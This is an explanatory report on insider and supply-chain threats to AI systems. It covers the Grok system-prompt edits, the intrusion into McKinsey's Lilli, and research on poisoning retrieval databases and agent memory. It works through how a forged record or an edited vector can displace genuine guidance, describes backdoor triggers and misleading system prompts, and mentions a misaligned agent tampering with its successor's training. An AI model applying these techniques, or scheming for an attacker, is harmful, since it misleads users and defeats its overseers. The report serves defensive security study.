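# Insider threats to AI systems: administrators, compromised databases and the supply chain

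## What an AI system stores and who can change it

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems will use that access to harm it. For AI systems, the threat includes tampering as well as spying and theft. An AI system's behaviour depends on its stored state, which consists of its training data, the numbers that training produced, its operator's instructions, the documents it searches, the notes it keeps and the software that connects them. Anyone who can change one of these items has write access to it, and can alter what the system does for people who never learn of the change.

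Some people have write access to an AI system because their job requires it, and others steal it. A supplier has write access before the victim does, and tampering at that stage is a supply-chain attack. Outsiders without write access can also influence the system by getting text into its input, which makes these prompt attacks the natural comparison for attacks that use write access.

### One request, step by step

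Suppose an insurance company with 3,000 employees runs an AI assistant for its staff, built from ordinary components. The company downloaded a language model whose developer publishes the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output), trained it a little further on old claims, and runs it on its own servers. A claims handler asks the assistant to check whether a customer's policy covers a burst pipe and, if it does, to draft a letter.

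The question goes first to the serving code, which is conventional software standing between the employee and the model. Microsoft, whose 365 Copilot is a commercial assistant of this kind, calls this part the orchestrator; it coordinates safety checks and logs each exchange for auditors. The serving code then builds the text that the model will receive. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, write that text as

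*C* = *A*(*I*, *H*, *p*, *q*)

where *q* is what the handler has just typed, *H* the conversation so far, *I* the instructions from the developer or operator, *p* whatever saved information the system fetches at this step, and *A* the mechanism that puts the four together. The handler controls *q* and part of *H*. Nearly everything else comes out of storage, as do the weights that turn *C* into an answer.

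Most of *I* is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The insurer's might be two pages long, with instructions to cite the clause, never promise a payment above the policy limit, and send suspected fraud to a particular team. *I* also includes settings, such as which version of the model to load.

The saved information *p* has two main sources. One is the retrieval database, a store of documents that the serving code searches for passages to add to the model's input. Here the documents are policy wordings and guidance notes. In Microsoft's product, the search covers only documents that the signed-in employee has permission to open. This protects secrets, but it doesn't stop the search from using a document that the handler is allowed to open and that somebody has rewritten.

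The other source is agent memory, the records an AI agent saves from earlier work and reads again later, such as a note that a handler likes short letters or that a builder's invoices need a second look. *Bad Memory* (2026) distinguishes memory that the platform manages out of the user's ordinary view from plain text files that the agent reads and sometimes updates. In the design that *MemLineage* (2026) analyses, the host software adds an entry when the user asks for one, and the agent adds entries when it judges something worth keeping.

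Stored information affects an AI system only once the system loads it. Xie and colleagues distinguish information that the system loads by default from information that it loads only through a search, a file access or a tool call. A doctored memory that loads by default can affect the next session, while a doctored note on burst pipes has no effect until someone asks about burst pipes.

The model's first output is a request to use a tool, a small program that looks up the customer's record. *MalTool* (2026) points out that a tool typically does not see the conversation but inherits the agent's other privileges, including access to the files that hold memory, the knowledge base and the user's credentials. Someone who controls one tool can therefore gain control of much of the rest of the system. After the tool returns the record, the model drafts the letter, the serving code returns it and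 saves the exchange, and a line may be added to memory.

### The suppliers behind it, and the access table

The insurer contributed little to the model's competence. The developer gathered an enormous body of text, much of it public, for the first stage of training (pre-training), then used smaller and mostly private sets of examples and ratings to shape the model's behaviour (post-training). Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish the two stages by who can influence the data. Anybody can publish text that may end up in pre-training, although they can't control whether it passes the developer's filters. Tampering with post-training data usually requires insider access.

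Poisoning is adding or changing data so that a model that trains on it or reads it behaves as an attacker wants. A European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), uses "data custodian" for whoever controls the permissions and integrity of the data a system needs, and notes that one system can have several. It also warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. Others who can change a system include the operators of the website that hosts its weights for download, the volunteers who maintain the software packages in its serving code, and the firms that sell its tools.

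Write access at the insurer is roughly as follows. It would differ in places at a company that rents its model over the internet, because nobody on its staff could change the weights.

| Stored item | Who can write to it | Users one change reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects; the developer's data staff | Potentially the users of every model trained on it, at every company | The life of those models, and longer if the developer reuses the data |
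| Private training data | The developer's staff and contractors; the insurer's data team for its own extra training | Everyone who uses the resulting model | Until somebody retrains from clean data |
| Weights before download | The developer's engineers; the hosting site | Every company that takes that copy | Until each company replaces the file |
| Weights on the insurer's servers | Machine-learning engineers; server administrators | All 3,000 employees | Until the next replacement |
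| System prompt and settings | The product team; administrators of the assistant | All 3,000, from their next conversation | Until someone edits them back |
| Retrieval database | Database administrators; any employee who may edit a source document | Whoever asks a question that brings up the passage | Until someone corrects the document and the search index updates |
| Agent memory | The handler, the agent itself, administrators | One handler, or a team if the memory is shared | Across sessions, until someone deletes the entry |
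| Tools | The toolmaker; staff who install updates | Everyone whose assistant calls the tool | Until a clean update or removal |
| Serving code | The insurer's programmers; authors of the packages it uses | All 3,000 employees | Until a clean release |

Changes made further upstream generally reach more people and last longer, but the person making them has less control over the result. The system prompt is an exception, because one edit takes seconds, needs no knowledge of machine learning and reaches the whole company. More people inside the firm can write to the retrieval database than to any other part of the system, and some of them are junior clerks who don't think of themselves as having access to an AI system.

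Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, similarly sorts attacks by timescale. Some take effect within a single call to the model, some within one session, and others across sessions through memory. The slowest can remain in weights or training data until some condition triggers them.

### Who the attacker is

An insider here is a person whose job gives them authorised access to the system, from an intern or administrator up to the chief executive. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) lists training data, source code, deployment infrastructure, the model and the data it retrieves as things insiders may have special access to or knowledge of. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, uses a broader definition that includes anyone who has or once had authorised access or knowledge, such as vendors and repair staff, and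 covers carelessness as well as malice.

Separating suppliers from insiders is useful because a supplier can tamper with a model, dataset, tool or package without having an account at the victim. A contractor with a login to the insurer's servers is an insider, while the firm that wrote the customer-lookup tool is a supplier.

An intruder with stolen credentials is an outsider who logs in as somebody else. A user types into the assistant. An outside author writes something the system will later take in, such as a web page, an email or a customer's letter. Both users and outside authors are unprivileged in Xie and colleagues' sense, meaning that they cannot edit memory directly or force the system to load anything, and must rely on its normal operation to carry their text further. One person can hold two of these positions. The claims handler is a user of the assistant and, if she is allowed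 to edit the guidance notes, also an insider with respect to the database. CISA also describes collusion, in which an outside group recruits an insider.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest administrators

An intruder who logs in with an administrator's password, and a phone code if the server requires one, can edit the system prompt, swap the weights file or rewrite the database just as the administrator could. The server has no way to check the intentions of whoever logs in. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists insiders and stolen credentials as routes to the same result, an altered model, configuration or execution environment. The two threats are therefore practically the same for a company deciding how much power to give any single account.

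In *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo call a dishonest employee a traitor and an intruder using someone else's account a masquerader. A traitor knows the systems and probably the security policies, while a masquerader may know far less. A masquerader is also likely to act out of character, because a stolen password doesn't give them the victim's habits. Card companies detect fraud on the same principle, by looking for unusual behavior. A traitor who does one bad thing during a normal working day stands out much less.

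Attacking an AI system often depends on knowing how its checks work. Banerjee and Aarne observe that someone who has seen the developer's data filters can craft poisoned data to get past them. A patient intruder can learn this too. In the fictional scenario that opens their report, foreign operatives steal engineers' credentials and then work out from inside how the filters operate.

Motives also differ. Many of the malicious insiders CISA describes want revenge for a missed promotion or a dismissal, and others want money. An administrator risks losing a job and getting a criminal record, while an intruder who chose the target from outside may live beyond the reach of prosecutors.

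Attributing an action to a person is the harder problem, because the log shows only the name on the account. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when the credentials are legitimate, malice, an honest mistake and a hijacked account look much alike. Booth's company sells a remedy, but the difficulty is real. A guilty administrator can claim that somebody stole the account, and a thief benefits if the company blames the administrator. Investigators sometimes infer who was responsible from the expertise the act required. Ben Salem and colleagues attribute the bugging of Greek politicians' mobile phones to an insider at least partly because the rogue software required intimate knowledge of the telephone switch. That inference is weaker if an outsider had time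 to study the switch.

### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

NIST's glossary entry *information security* sets out the field's three traditional aims. Confidentiality means keeping access and disclosure within authorised limits, availability means timely and reliable access, and integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. A thief who copies the insurer's weights breaches confidentiality without changing the assistant's answers. Someone who knocks the servers offline attacks availability, and the outage is obvious. Someone who changes a payment limit in the system prompt violates integrity, and the assistant then gives wrong answers even though the service may still be running and its secrets may be safe.

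Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity is neglected in AI compared with availability and confidentiality. Companies work to prevent outages because they lose money immediately, and there is already a detailed framework for defending against the theft of weights. They also think integrity is harder to protect in a model than in ordinary software. A security tool can flag a malicious change in a program's code, but poisoned training data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour, where there is no separate change to flag.

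They divide integrity attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect developers to catch most sabotage through routine performance tests, and they rank subversion by how hard it is to detect. A political slant in every answer is fairly easy to find by asking enough political questions. Hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a cue is harder to find. The worst case, in their view, would be a secret loyalty, where the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a cue. They judged that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness and agency for this but might soon acquire them.

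The distinction between sabotage and subversion is not sharp. One of their examples of subversion is a military drone that fails to engage targets carrying a certain marker, which is also a loss of performance, but a selective one. Selectivity seems to be the main difference, and it applies to other stored state too. Deleting half the insurer's guidance notes is sabotage, while changing one note so that claims from a particular repair firm skip review is subversion, which far fewer people would notice.

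A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called a trigger, is present. A trigger can be a phrase, a string of meaningless characters or a feature of the setting, such as signs that the model is working on a government's code. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor unless the testers happen to include the trigger. An attacker can also require two triggers at once, so that testers who happen to include only one see nothing unusual. In the insurer's case, a backdoored model might assess thousands of claims correctly but approve any that contain a particular odd phrase.

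### Who would bother

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of threat actor. Their likelihoods are judgements and do not rest on a count of cases.

They consider nation-states the most likely attackers because they have money, skill, strategic reasons and a record of similar operations. The main restraint on states is the risk of diplomatic damage and retaliation. They rate insiders as moderately likely to attack. The threat of prosecution deters insiders, but access and knowledge make those who try more likely to succeed. They single out executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need, but also include junior engineers, who handle the training pipelines directly. They rate terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try too, but less likely than states to succeed, and probably limited to crude means such as poisoning public datasets. The last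 kind of attacker is a misaligned AI agent, a system whose goals have drifted from its developers' intentions and which might tamper with the training of its successor. They give it no comparable rating and say only that models may gain the necessary abilities in the near future.

These types of actor overlap, and one type can act from several of the positions described earlier. A state, for example, can recruit an employee, steal an account or publish poisoned web pages.

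Banerjee and Aarne exclude ordinary criminals because, they argue, corrupting a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose systems) pays badly compared with ransomware or theft. That may be true of frontier models, but it does not apply to the insurer, where altering one guidance note could send money to an accomplice. Older evidence also supports including ordinary criminals. A study of insider cases in banking and finance, which Ben Salem and colleagues summarise, found that the motive was financial gain and that most incidents required little technical sophistication.

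### Attacks through the prompt

A prompt attack works only through text that the model reads. It is direct when a user types it and indirect when somebody plants it in outside content. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a customer's letter as though the insurer had written it. The attacker needs no account, no accomplice and no knowledge of the servers, which is a large advantage over every kind of tampering in the table except the poisoning of public data. The effect is usually brief. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists prompt attacks as lasting a single session, but Xie and colleagues show that this limit no longer holds for agents with memory. An outsider's text can lead the agent to save something that steers a later session, after the attacker has gone. The outsider has then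 changed stored state without having write access to it, because the agent made the change.

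## Changing the instructions of a deployed model

A system prompt is ordinary text that a company can keep in a code repository, a settings file or a database. When someone starts a conversation, the serving code loads the text and fills in the parts that vary. Elon Musk's AI company xAI has published the files it uses for its chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces one of these files, a template that includes a line about searching the web only if search is on and a passage about remembering past conversations only if memory is on.

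The model retains nothing of the system prompt between conversations and has to read it again every time, so one edit affects every user. A model with weights *θ* gives each possible answer *y* a probability Pr(*y* | *C*; *θ*), where *C* is the assembled text described earlier and always includes the system prompt *I*. If someone alters *I*, the model computes every later answer from different input, although *θ* is unchanged. Retraining a model takes far more work. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports the view of Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, that editing the prompt can alter a chatbot quickly without a full update.

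An edit to a deployed model's instructions can reach every conversation without visibly changing every answer. If somebody at the insurer adds a line about burst pipes, the model will also receive that line with questions about stolen cars, where it will probably have no effect. How visible an edit is depends on its subject and on how closely the model follows it.

Where a company stores the prompt determines who can change it and what traces a change leaves. xAI has a code review process for prompt changes, while the consulting firm McKinsey reportedly kept its assistant's prompts in a database. Instructions can also arrive in a downloaded model file or in a software update, as happened with Amazon's coding assistant Q.

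### February 2025: sources to ignore

On 22 and 23 February 2025, people asked Grok 3 who spreads the most misinformation on X. Some had turned on a setting that displays the model's chain of thought, the text it produces before answering. That text contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Reason, 2025). The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) places the line among Grok's search instructions, so the edit limited the evidence the model would consider but did not dictate an answer. The edit worked imperfectly, since in an archived conversation described by Euronews (2025), Grok's reply revealed the instruction and still called Musk a notable contender.

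Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who ran engineering, confirmed the change on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out. This account describes no review that the employee had to pass. Babuschkin wished the employee had asked first, which suggests that asking was optional and that one person could change the live prompt alone.

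Outsiders could check some of this. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports that its journalists reproduced the behaviour once, and that Grok was naming Trump again by Sunday morning. Euronews's fact-checkers corroborated the removal. xAI is the only source for the employee's identity and motive, and for the claim that Musk was not involved. The public accounts also don't establish when the line was added, so the duration can't be stated more precisely than "briefly".

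Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should because xAI let users see its prompts. Users did find the line, which partly supports him, but they found it because it happened to appear in the displayed reasoning. The Decoder reported that the prompt also told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction was meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident. In these accounts, xAI promised no new controls, and less than three months later somebody changed the prompt again.

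### May 2025: one answer to every question

In a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The statement did not include the edited text, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* reproduces wording said to come from the prompt. That wording ends with an instruction to apply it "even if the query is unrelated".

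That last clause would explain why Grok answered questions about video games, a baseball player's salary and the renaming of the streaming service HBO Max with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the same kind of reply when she posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), she notes that chatbot answers normally vary, but these made nearly identical points whatever the question. She concludes that somebody had probably hard-coded the response and then made a mistake that triggered it far too often.

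Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC reproduced the replies as well. The episode lasted several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI explained it nearly two days after the edit.

xAI said that whoever did it had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. It did not say how, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that it also left unexplained why the change went unnoticed at first. Somebody may have had emergency permissions, or the review may have been a convention that the software did not enforce. These are guesses, and they would call for different repairs. The company made three promises: it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change; it would add checks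 to stop employees from changing the prompt without review; and it would set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. It later blamed the same edit for a reply in which Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

There is strong evidence that something in Grok's instructions had changed, because independent people got the same odd result from unrelated questions. The only evidence about who changed it is xAI's statement. Grok's own comments add no evidence, because a chatbot has no special access to its company's access logs. When CNBC asked whether somebody had programmed it to promote the claim, Grok answered no. After xAI's statement, its replies blamed a rogue employee, which could easily be a paraphrase of the press coverage.

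### July 2025: the company's own edits

In early July xAI changed Grok's instructions on purpose. The new prompt told the bot to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It also told the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. On Tuesday 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also produced antisemitic stereotypes about a person's surname, and violent rape narratives when users asked for them. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims that day. Turkey blocked some access to the bot, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

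xAI's later account put the blame elsewhere. In the statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, an update to the code upstream of the bot, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. Engineers tested the lines separately to find the ones that mattered. They blamed a line about not being afraid to offend, another about matching the tone and context of a post, and a third about replying like a human and keeping things engaging. Together, the company said, these made the bot reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. So the instructions also made Grok easier for outsiders to steer with their posts, which is the ordinary prompt attack.

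The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, although the company had promised a monitoring team in May. The company apologised, deleted the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

Nobody at xAI called the July changes unauthorised. The "politically incorrect" line was company policy, and the upstream update was a mistake by people doing their jobs. Yet the result was at least as bad as May's and plainly worse than February's, when a rogue edit made some answers about misinformation less complete. Whether the right person approved a change is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A review process that worked perfectly would have stopped the 14 May edit but let the July policy through. Requiring a second person's approval has the same limit if both people want the edit or work for the person who wants it.

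Whether an edit counts as tampering also depends on the authority of the person making it. Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post of 12 July in which Musk describes spending several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt. If a junior engineer had done that without permission, it would count as tampering. Musk has the authority as owner, but in either case users wouldn't know about the edit unless somebody told them.

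### How far the edits moved Grok

The New York Times tried to measure how xAI's prompt edits changed Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters ran Grok through its programming interface with prompts xAI had used at different dates, and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. This comes close to isolating the prompt's effect, as long as the model behind the interface stays the same.

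With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from early July, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

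A few sentences of instructions can shift a large share of a chatbot's political answers, and some will shift in a direction the editor didn't want. Musk complained in the same 12 July post that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model, while xAI's apology had stressed that the fault was independent of the model. Both can be partly true, because a prompt can bring out what a model learned in training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models learn from unfiltered online text and that the July instructions seem to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it.

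### McKinsey's Lilli

All the Grok edits came from inside the company, and users noticed them because it answers in public. Neither was true of Lilli, the assistant McKinsey built for its roughly 40,000 staff.

On 28 February 2026, an automated hacking agent from CodeWall, a security startup, got into Lilli's production database from the open internet without a password. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says that within two hours the agent could both read and write to the database, through a long-known type of web flaw. The database also held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall counted 95 sets of prompts and model settings, covering 12 types of model, and DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) adds that the prompts had no dedicated access restrictions.

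An intruder with that access could have rewritten Lilli's instructions without releasing any new software. CodeWall suggests that the intruder could have made Lilli subtly skew its financial models or risk assessments, which consultants would tend to trust because they came from their own firm's tool. It also suggests that the intruder could have made Lilli place confidential facts in answers that staff then paste into client documents, or removed the instructions that stop it from disclosing internal data. CodeWall does not report changing a prompt, so the case provides evidence about access but not about how Lilli would have behaved afterwards.

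McKinsey confirmed the flaw and said it had fixed it within hours (*Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool*, 2026). The firm also said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. A person close to the firm told the Financial Times that the files whose names CodeWall listed were stored separately and "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*).

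The statement concerns confidentiality, and McKinsey did not address integrity, meaning whether anyone had altered a prompt. That omission matters because the flaw may have existed for a long time. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder and by his own account its only employee, told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's tools and outside testers had missed it for more than two years.

CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and there are reasons to discount parts of its account. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a critical commentary, accepts that the vulnerability was probably serious but objects that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof and blurred what its agent could have reached with what it actually opened. The commentary also disputes CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no log trail. That depends on the company, since some log database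 changes and keep old versions of their settings. However, Price says that McKinsey's staff proofread and amended CodeWall's post before publication, which makes outright invention unlikely.

*McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* (D'Angelo, 2026) concludes that the public record supports the general account of the incident, though not every number, which seems right. The entry point was a conventional software bug. Its consequences were unusual because prompts, search settings and routing rules were stored as database rows, which anyone with write access could change. Tampering with a database corrupts records in most business software, but here it could have changed how an assistant used by 40,000 people behaved.

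### Prompts written to mislead

The edit of 14 May was easy to notice because it affected answers about baseball. A careful attacker would avoid such an obvious effect. They could slip a few lines into an existing prompt, or write a malicious prompt and get people to use it, much as a phishing site gets people to type in their passwords.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested the second approach by comparing a chatbot that had a default prompt with others prompted to draw out personal details. The malicious chatbots used one of three strategies, which were asking directly, appealing to benefits for the user, or reciprocity. People did disclose information to them. Such an attacker needs no access to servers, because services such as OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and character.ai let third parties set up a public chatbot with only a system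 prompt.

In *CAIN*, Pham and Le (2025) studied system prompts that make a model give misleading answers to chosen questions without affecting its other answers, like a backdoor triggered by the question itself. Such a prompt could make Lilli give sound advice on everything except one company's shares.

The work is now called SPECTRE. Promptfoo's *Conditional Prompt Hijack* lists the systems it covers: versions of Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Pythia with between 7 and 32 billion weights, as well as commercial models reached over the internet. The open models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models might resist a misleading prompt better, or they might follow it more faithfully, since much of their training teaches them to follow the operator's instructions.

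A poisoned prompt is much easier to detect and undo than a backdoor in the weights because it is text. An administrator can compare it with an approved copy and restore the original in seconds. This works only if somebody makes the comparison and the attacker can't edit the approved copy.

### Whether a published prompt is the one in use

xAI's main remedy in May was to publish. This did help in July, when Hansen and journalists could discuss the wording of the new instructions while the trouble was still unfolding. It also showed how little a published file guarantees. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for the line about not being afraid to offend people, which xAI had named as a cause of the July posts, and found that it wasn't in the history of the published prompts. Willison says that xAI was updating the repository by hand, and recommends that it update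 automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

Automatic updates would keep anyone from forgetting to publish a change, but they would not necessarily have caught the July failure, in which a change to upstream code brought in old instructions. A published template can stay the same while the serving code adds another passage or turns on one of the template's switches. To see such changes, readers would need the final assembled text, part of which is private because it contains users' conversations and memories. The New York Times replay is also limited because it shows how those prompts affect Grok, but not whether other instructions were present when people used the bot on X.

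Asking a model for its instructions is no substitute for checking them directly. The survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) reports Zhang and Ippolito's objection that earlier studies had not verified whether the prompts they extracted from models were genuine.

The survey also notes that openness can make it easier for users to get around a prompt's safety instructions. Willison's post gives an example of the uncertainty when a prompt is hidden. A user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, refused to show its prompt. Another user then seemed to extract it, which suggested that the refusal was only a display bug. Willison later added that the model might have searched for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt and repeated that, and concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell.

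Outside testers can expose a mismatch by running the published prompt on the same model. If it never produces answers that the public bot gives regularly, something else is probably affecting the bot's answers. A match is much weaker evidence, because the tests may not have triggered an instruction that applies only in some cases. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues more generally that a model's answers alone cannot show which part of the system produced them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) starts from the same problem and lists a cheaper system prompt among the substitutions a provider could make without the customer seeing. Its proposed proof would let a customer verify that a compliant computation took place, but it deliberately keeps system prompts hidden, so it would not show whether the served wording matches the published wording.

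*AEX* (2026) describes a way for a provider to sign the link between a request and its response, which would reveal whether a middleman had rewritten either one. The paper states that this signature does not prove there were no hidden prompts, and if the signer is dishonest, it proves only that they signed the exchange.

Stronger evidence would have to come from something the provider cannot secretly change. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses a protected area of a processor that measures the program running inside it and signs that measurement together with the input and the response. If the measured program included both the published prompt and the code that assembles the model's input, a user could check that this prompt and code had produced a particular answer. The user would still have to read the prompt to judge whether it was good.

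## Altering retrieval databases and agent memory

Companies usually keep an assistant's documents and memories in databases, as McKinsey did with Lilli's prompts. An altered record affects an answer only when a search retrieves it, so the alteration is harder to notice than a change to the system prompt.

### How a search chooses records

The search compares numbers, not words. An encoder, a small model separate from the one that writes the answers, turns each stored text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When the claims handler asks about a burst pipe, the encoder turns her question into a vector as well, and the search scores the stored records against it. A common score is cosine similarity:

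cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here *u* is the question's vector, *v* is a record's vector, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The product *u* · *v* is found by multiplying the vectors' matching numbers and adding up the results. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way. The serving code puts the *k* highest-scoring records, the "top *k*", into the model's input, and *k* is usually small.

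Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show how a forgery works. Suppose the handler's question has the vector (4, 3), *k* is 2, and somebody adds one forged note to the insurer's database.

| Record | Vector | Score against (4, 3) | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause covering burst pipes | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 1 | 2 |
| Exclusion for houses left unheated | (5, 12) | 56/65 ≈ 0.86 | 2 | 3 |
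| Note on stolen cars | (0, 1) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| Forged note on burst pipes | (12, 5) | 63/65 ≈ 0.97 | – | 1 |

The forged note pushes the exclusion out of the top two results, so the model now receives the note and the clause instead of the clause and the exclusion. The exclusion is still in the database, unchanged, but if the forged note says that the company now pays for every burst pipe, nothing in the model's input contradicts it.

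### The two conditions for a false record

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out what such a record has to do. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the research name for this design.) The search must retrieve the record for the target question, and the record must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Leaving aside mistakes that the model would have made anyway,

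Pr(attack succeeds) = Pr(retrieved) × Pr(target answer | retrieved)

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would score extremely well in the search but would not supply an answer. An earlier attack used meaningless strings of characters that the search retrieved for many different questions, but Zou and colleagues found that these strings could not make the model give a chosen answer. They therefore built each false text from two parts, one to match the question and the other to supply the answer.

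Researchers added five false texts per target question to a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, while five rival attacks each succeeded less than 70% of the time. The attacker in this test could not read the database or query the encoder or the model. Paraphrasing and filtering out improbable wording did not protect the system well enough. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reduced the number of false texts needed to one per question.

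These attacks require knowing roughly what people will ask. That is hard for a stranger who edits Wikipedia or sets up a fake news site, two of the routes that Zou and colleagues mention. Their third route is an insider adding texts to a company's private database. An insider at the insurer would already know what claims handlers ask every day.

### What database access adds

The attacker in PoisonedRAG can only add texts, but a database administrator or an installed malicious tool can also change and delete existing ones. *MalTool* lists inserting false records and deleting true ones among the things such a tool can do to an agent's memory and knowledge base.

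Deletion makes forgery easier, because if the administrator deletes the exclusion for unheated houses, the forged note no longer has to outrank it. The deletion might even be enough without the forged note, since a model that reads only the general clause will probably answer that the policy covers the pipe.

The administrator may also be able to edit the vectors. An outsider has to write text that the encoder will place near the question, but someone with write access to the vector field can bypass the encoder and store any numbers. Giving the forged note the vector (4, 3) raises its score to 1, whatever its text says. Changing the exclusion's vector to (−3, 4) lowers its score to 0. The search would then no longer return the exclusion for this question, even though an auditor who opened it would find every word correct. Rebuilding the vectors from the texts would undo both edits, but it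 would not repair altered text.

Records also carry labels such as a date, an owner and a source, which the serving code can use to decide what to keep and who may see it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that systems which keep recent or frequently used entries may preserve an attacker's records while discarding legitimate ones. An attacker could exploit that rule by giving a record a false date. They also describe a study in which a shared memory returned one user's entries to another. Filtering by owner could block that leak, but only if the owner labels are accurate. Somebody who can rewrite the labels could slip a record into a colleague's results, or hide the correct guidance from the people who need it.

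### How an agent writes its own memory

People write most of the documents in a retrieval database, whereas an agent writes much of its own memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, expresses the cycle in two steps:

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

At the start of session *t*, the system uses the user's request *x*ₜ to search the memory *M*ₜ₋₁ left by the previous session, and adds the results *c*ₜ to the model's input. The agent's work then produces a record *τ*ₜ of what it read, did and answered. When the session ends, an update step *U* turns that record into new memory, perhaps by extracting facts or merging them with older entries. A false statement in *τ*ₜ can therefore end up in memory.

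Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four routes into an agent's long-term memory. The most direct is an explicit instruction to remember something. This should come from the user, but an agent may also obey one it finds on a web page. The second is a standing instruction, found in many agents' system prompts, to save whatever seems useful, which leaves the judgement to the model. The third is the summary an agent writes when a conversation gets too long. Text that an attacker has repeated several times tends to end up in the summary, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance.

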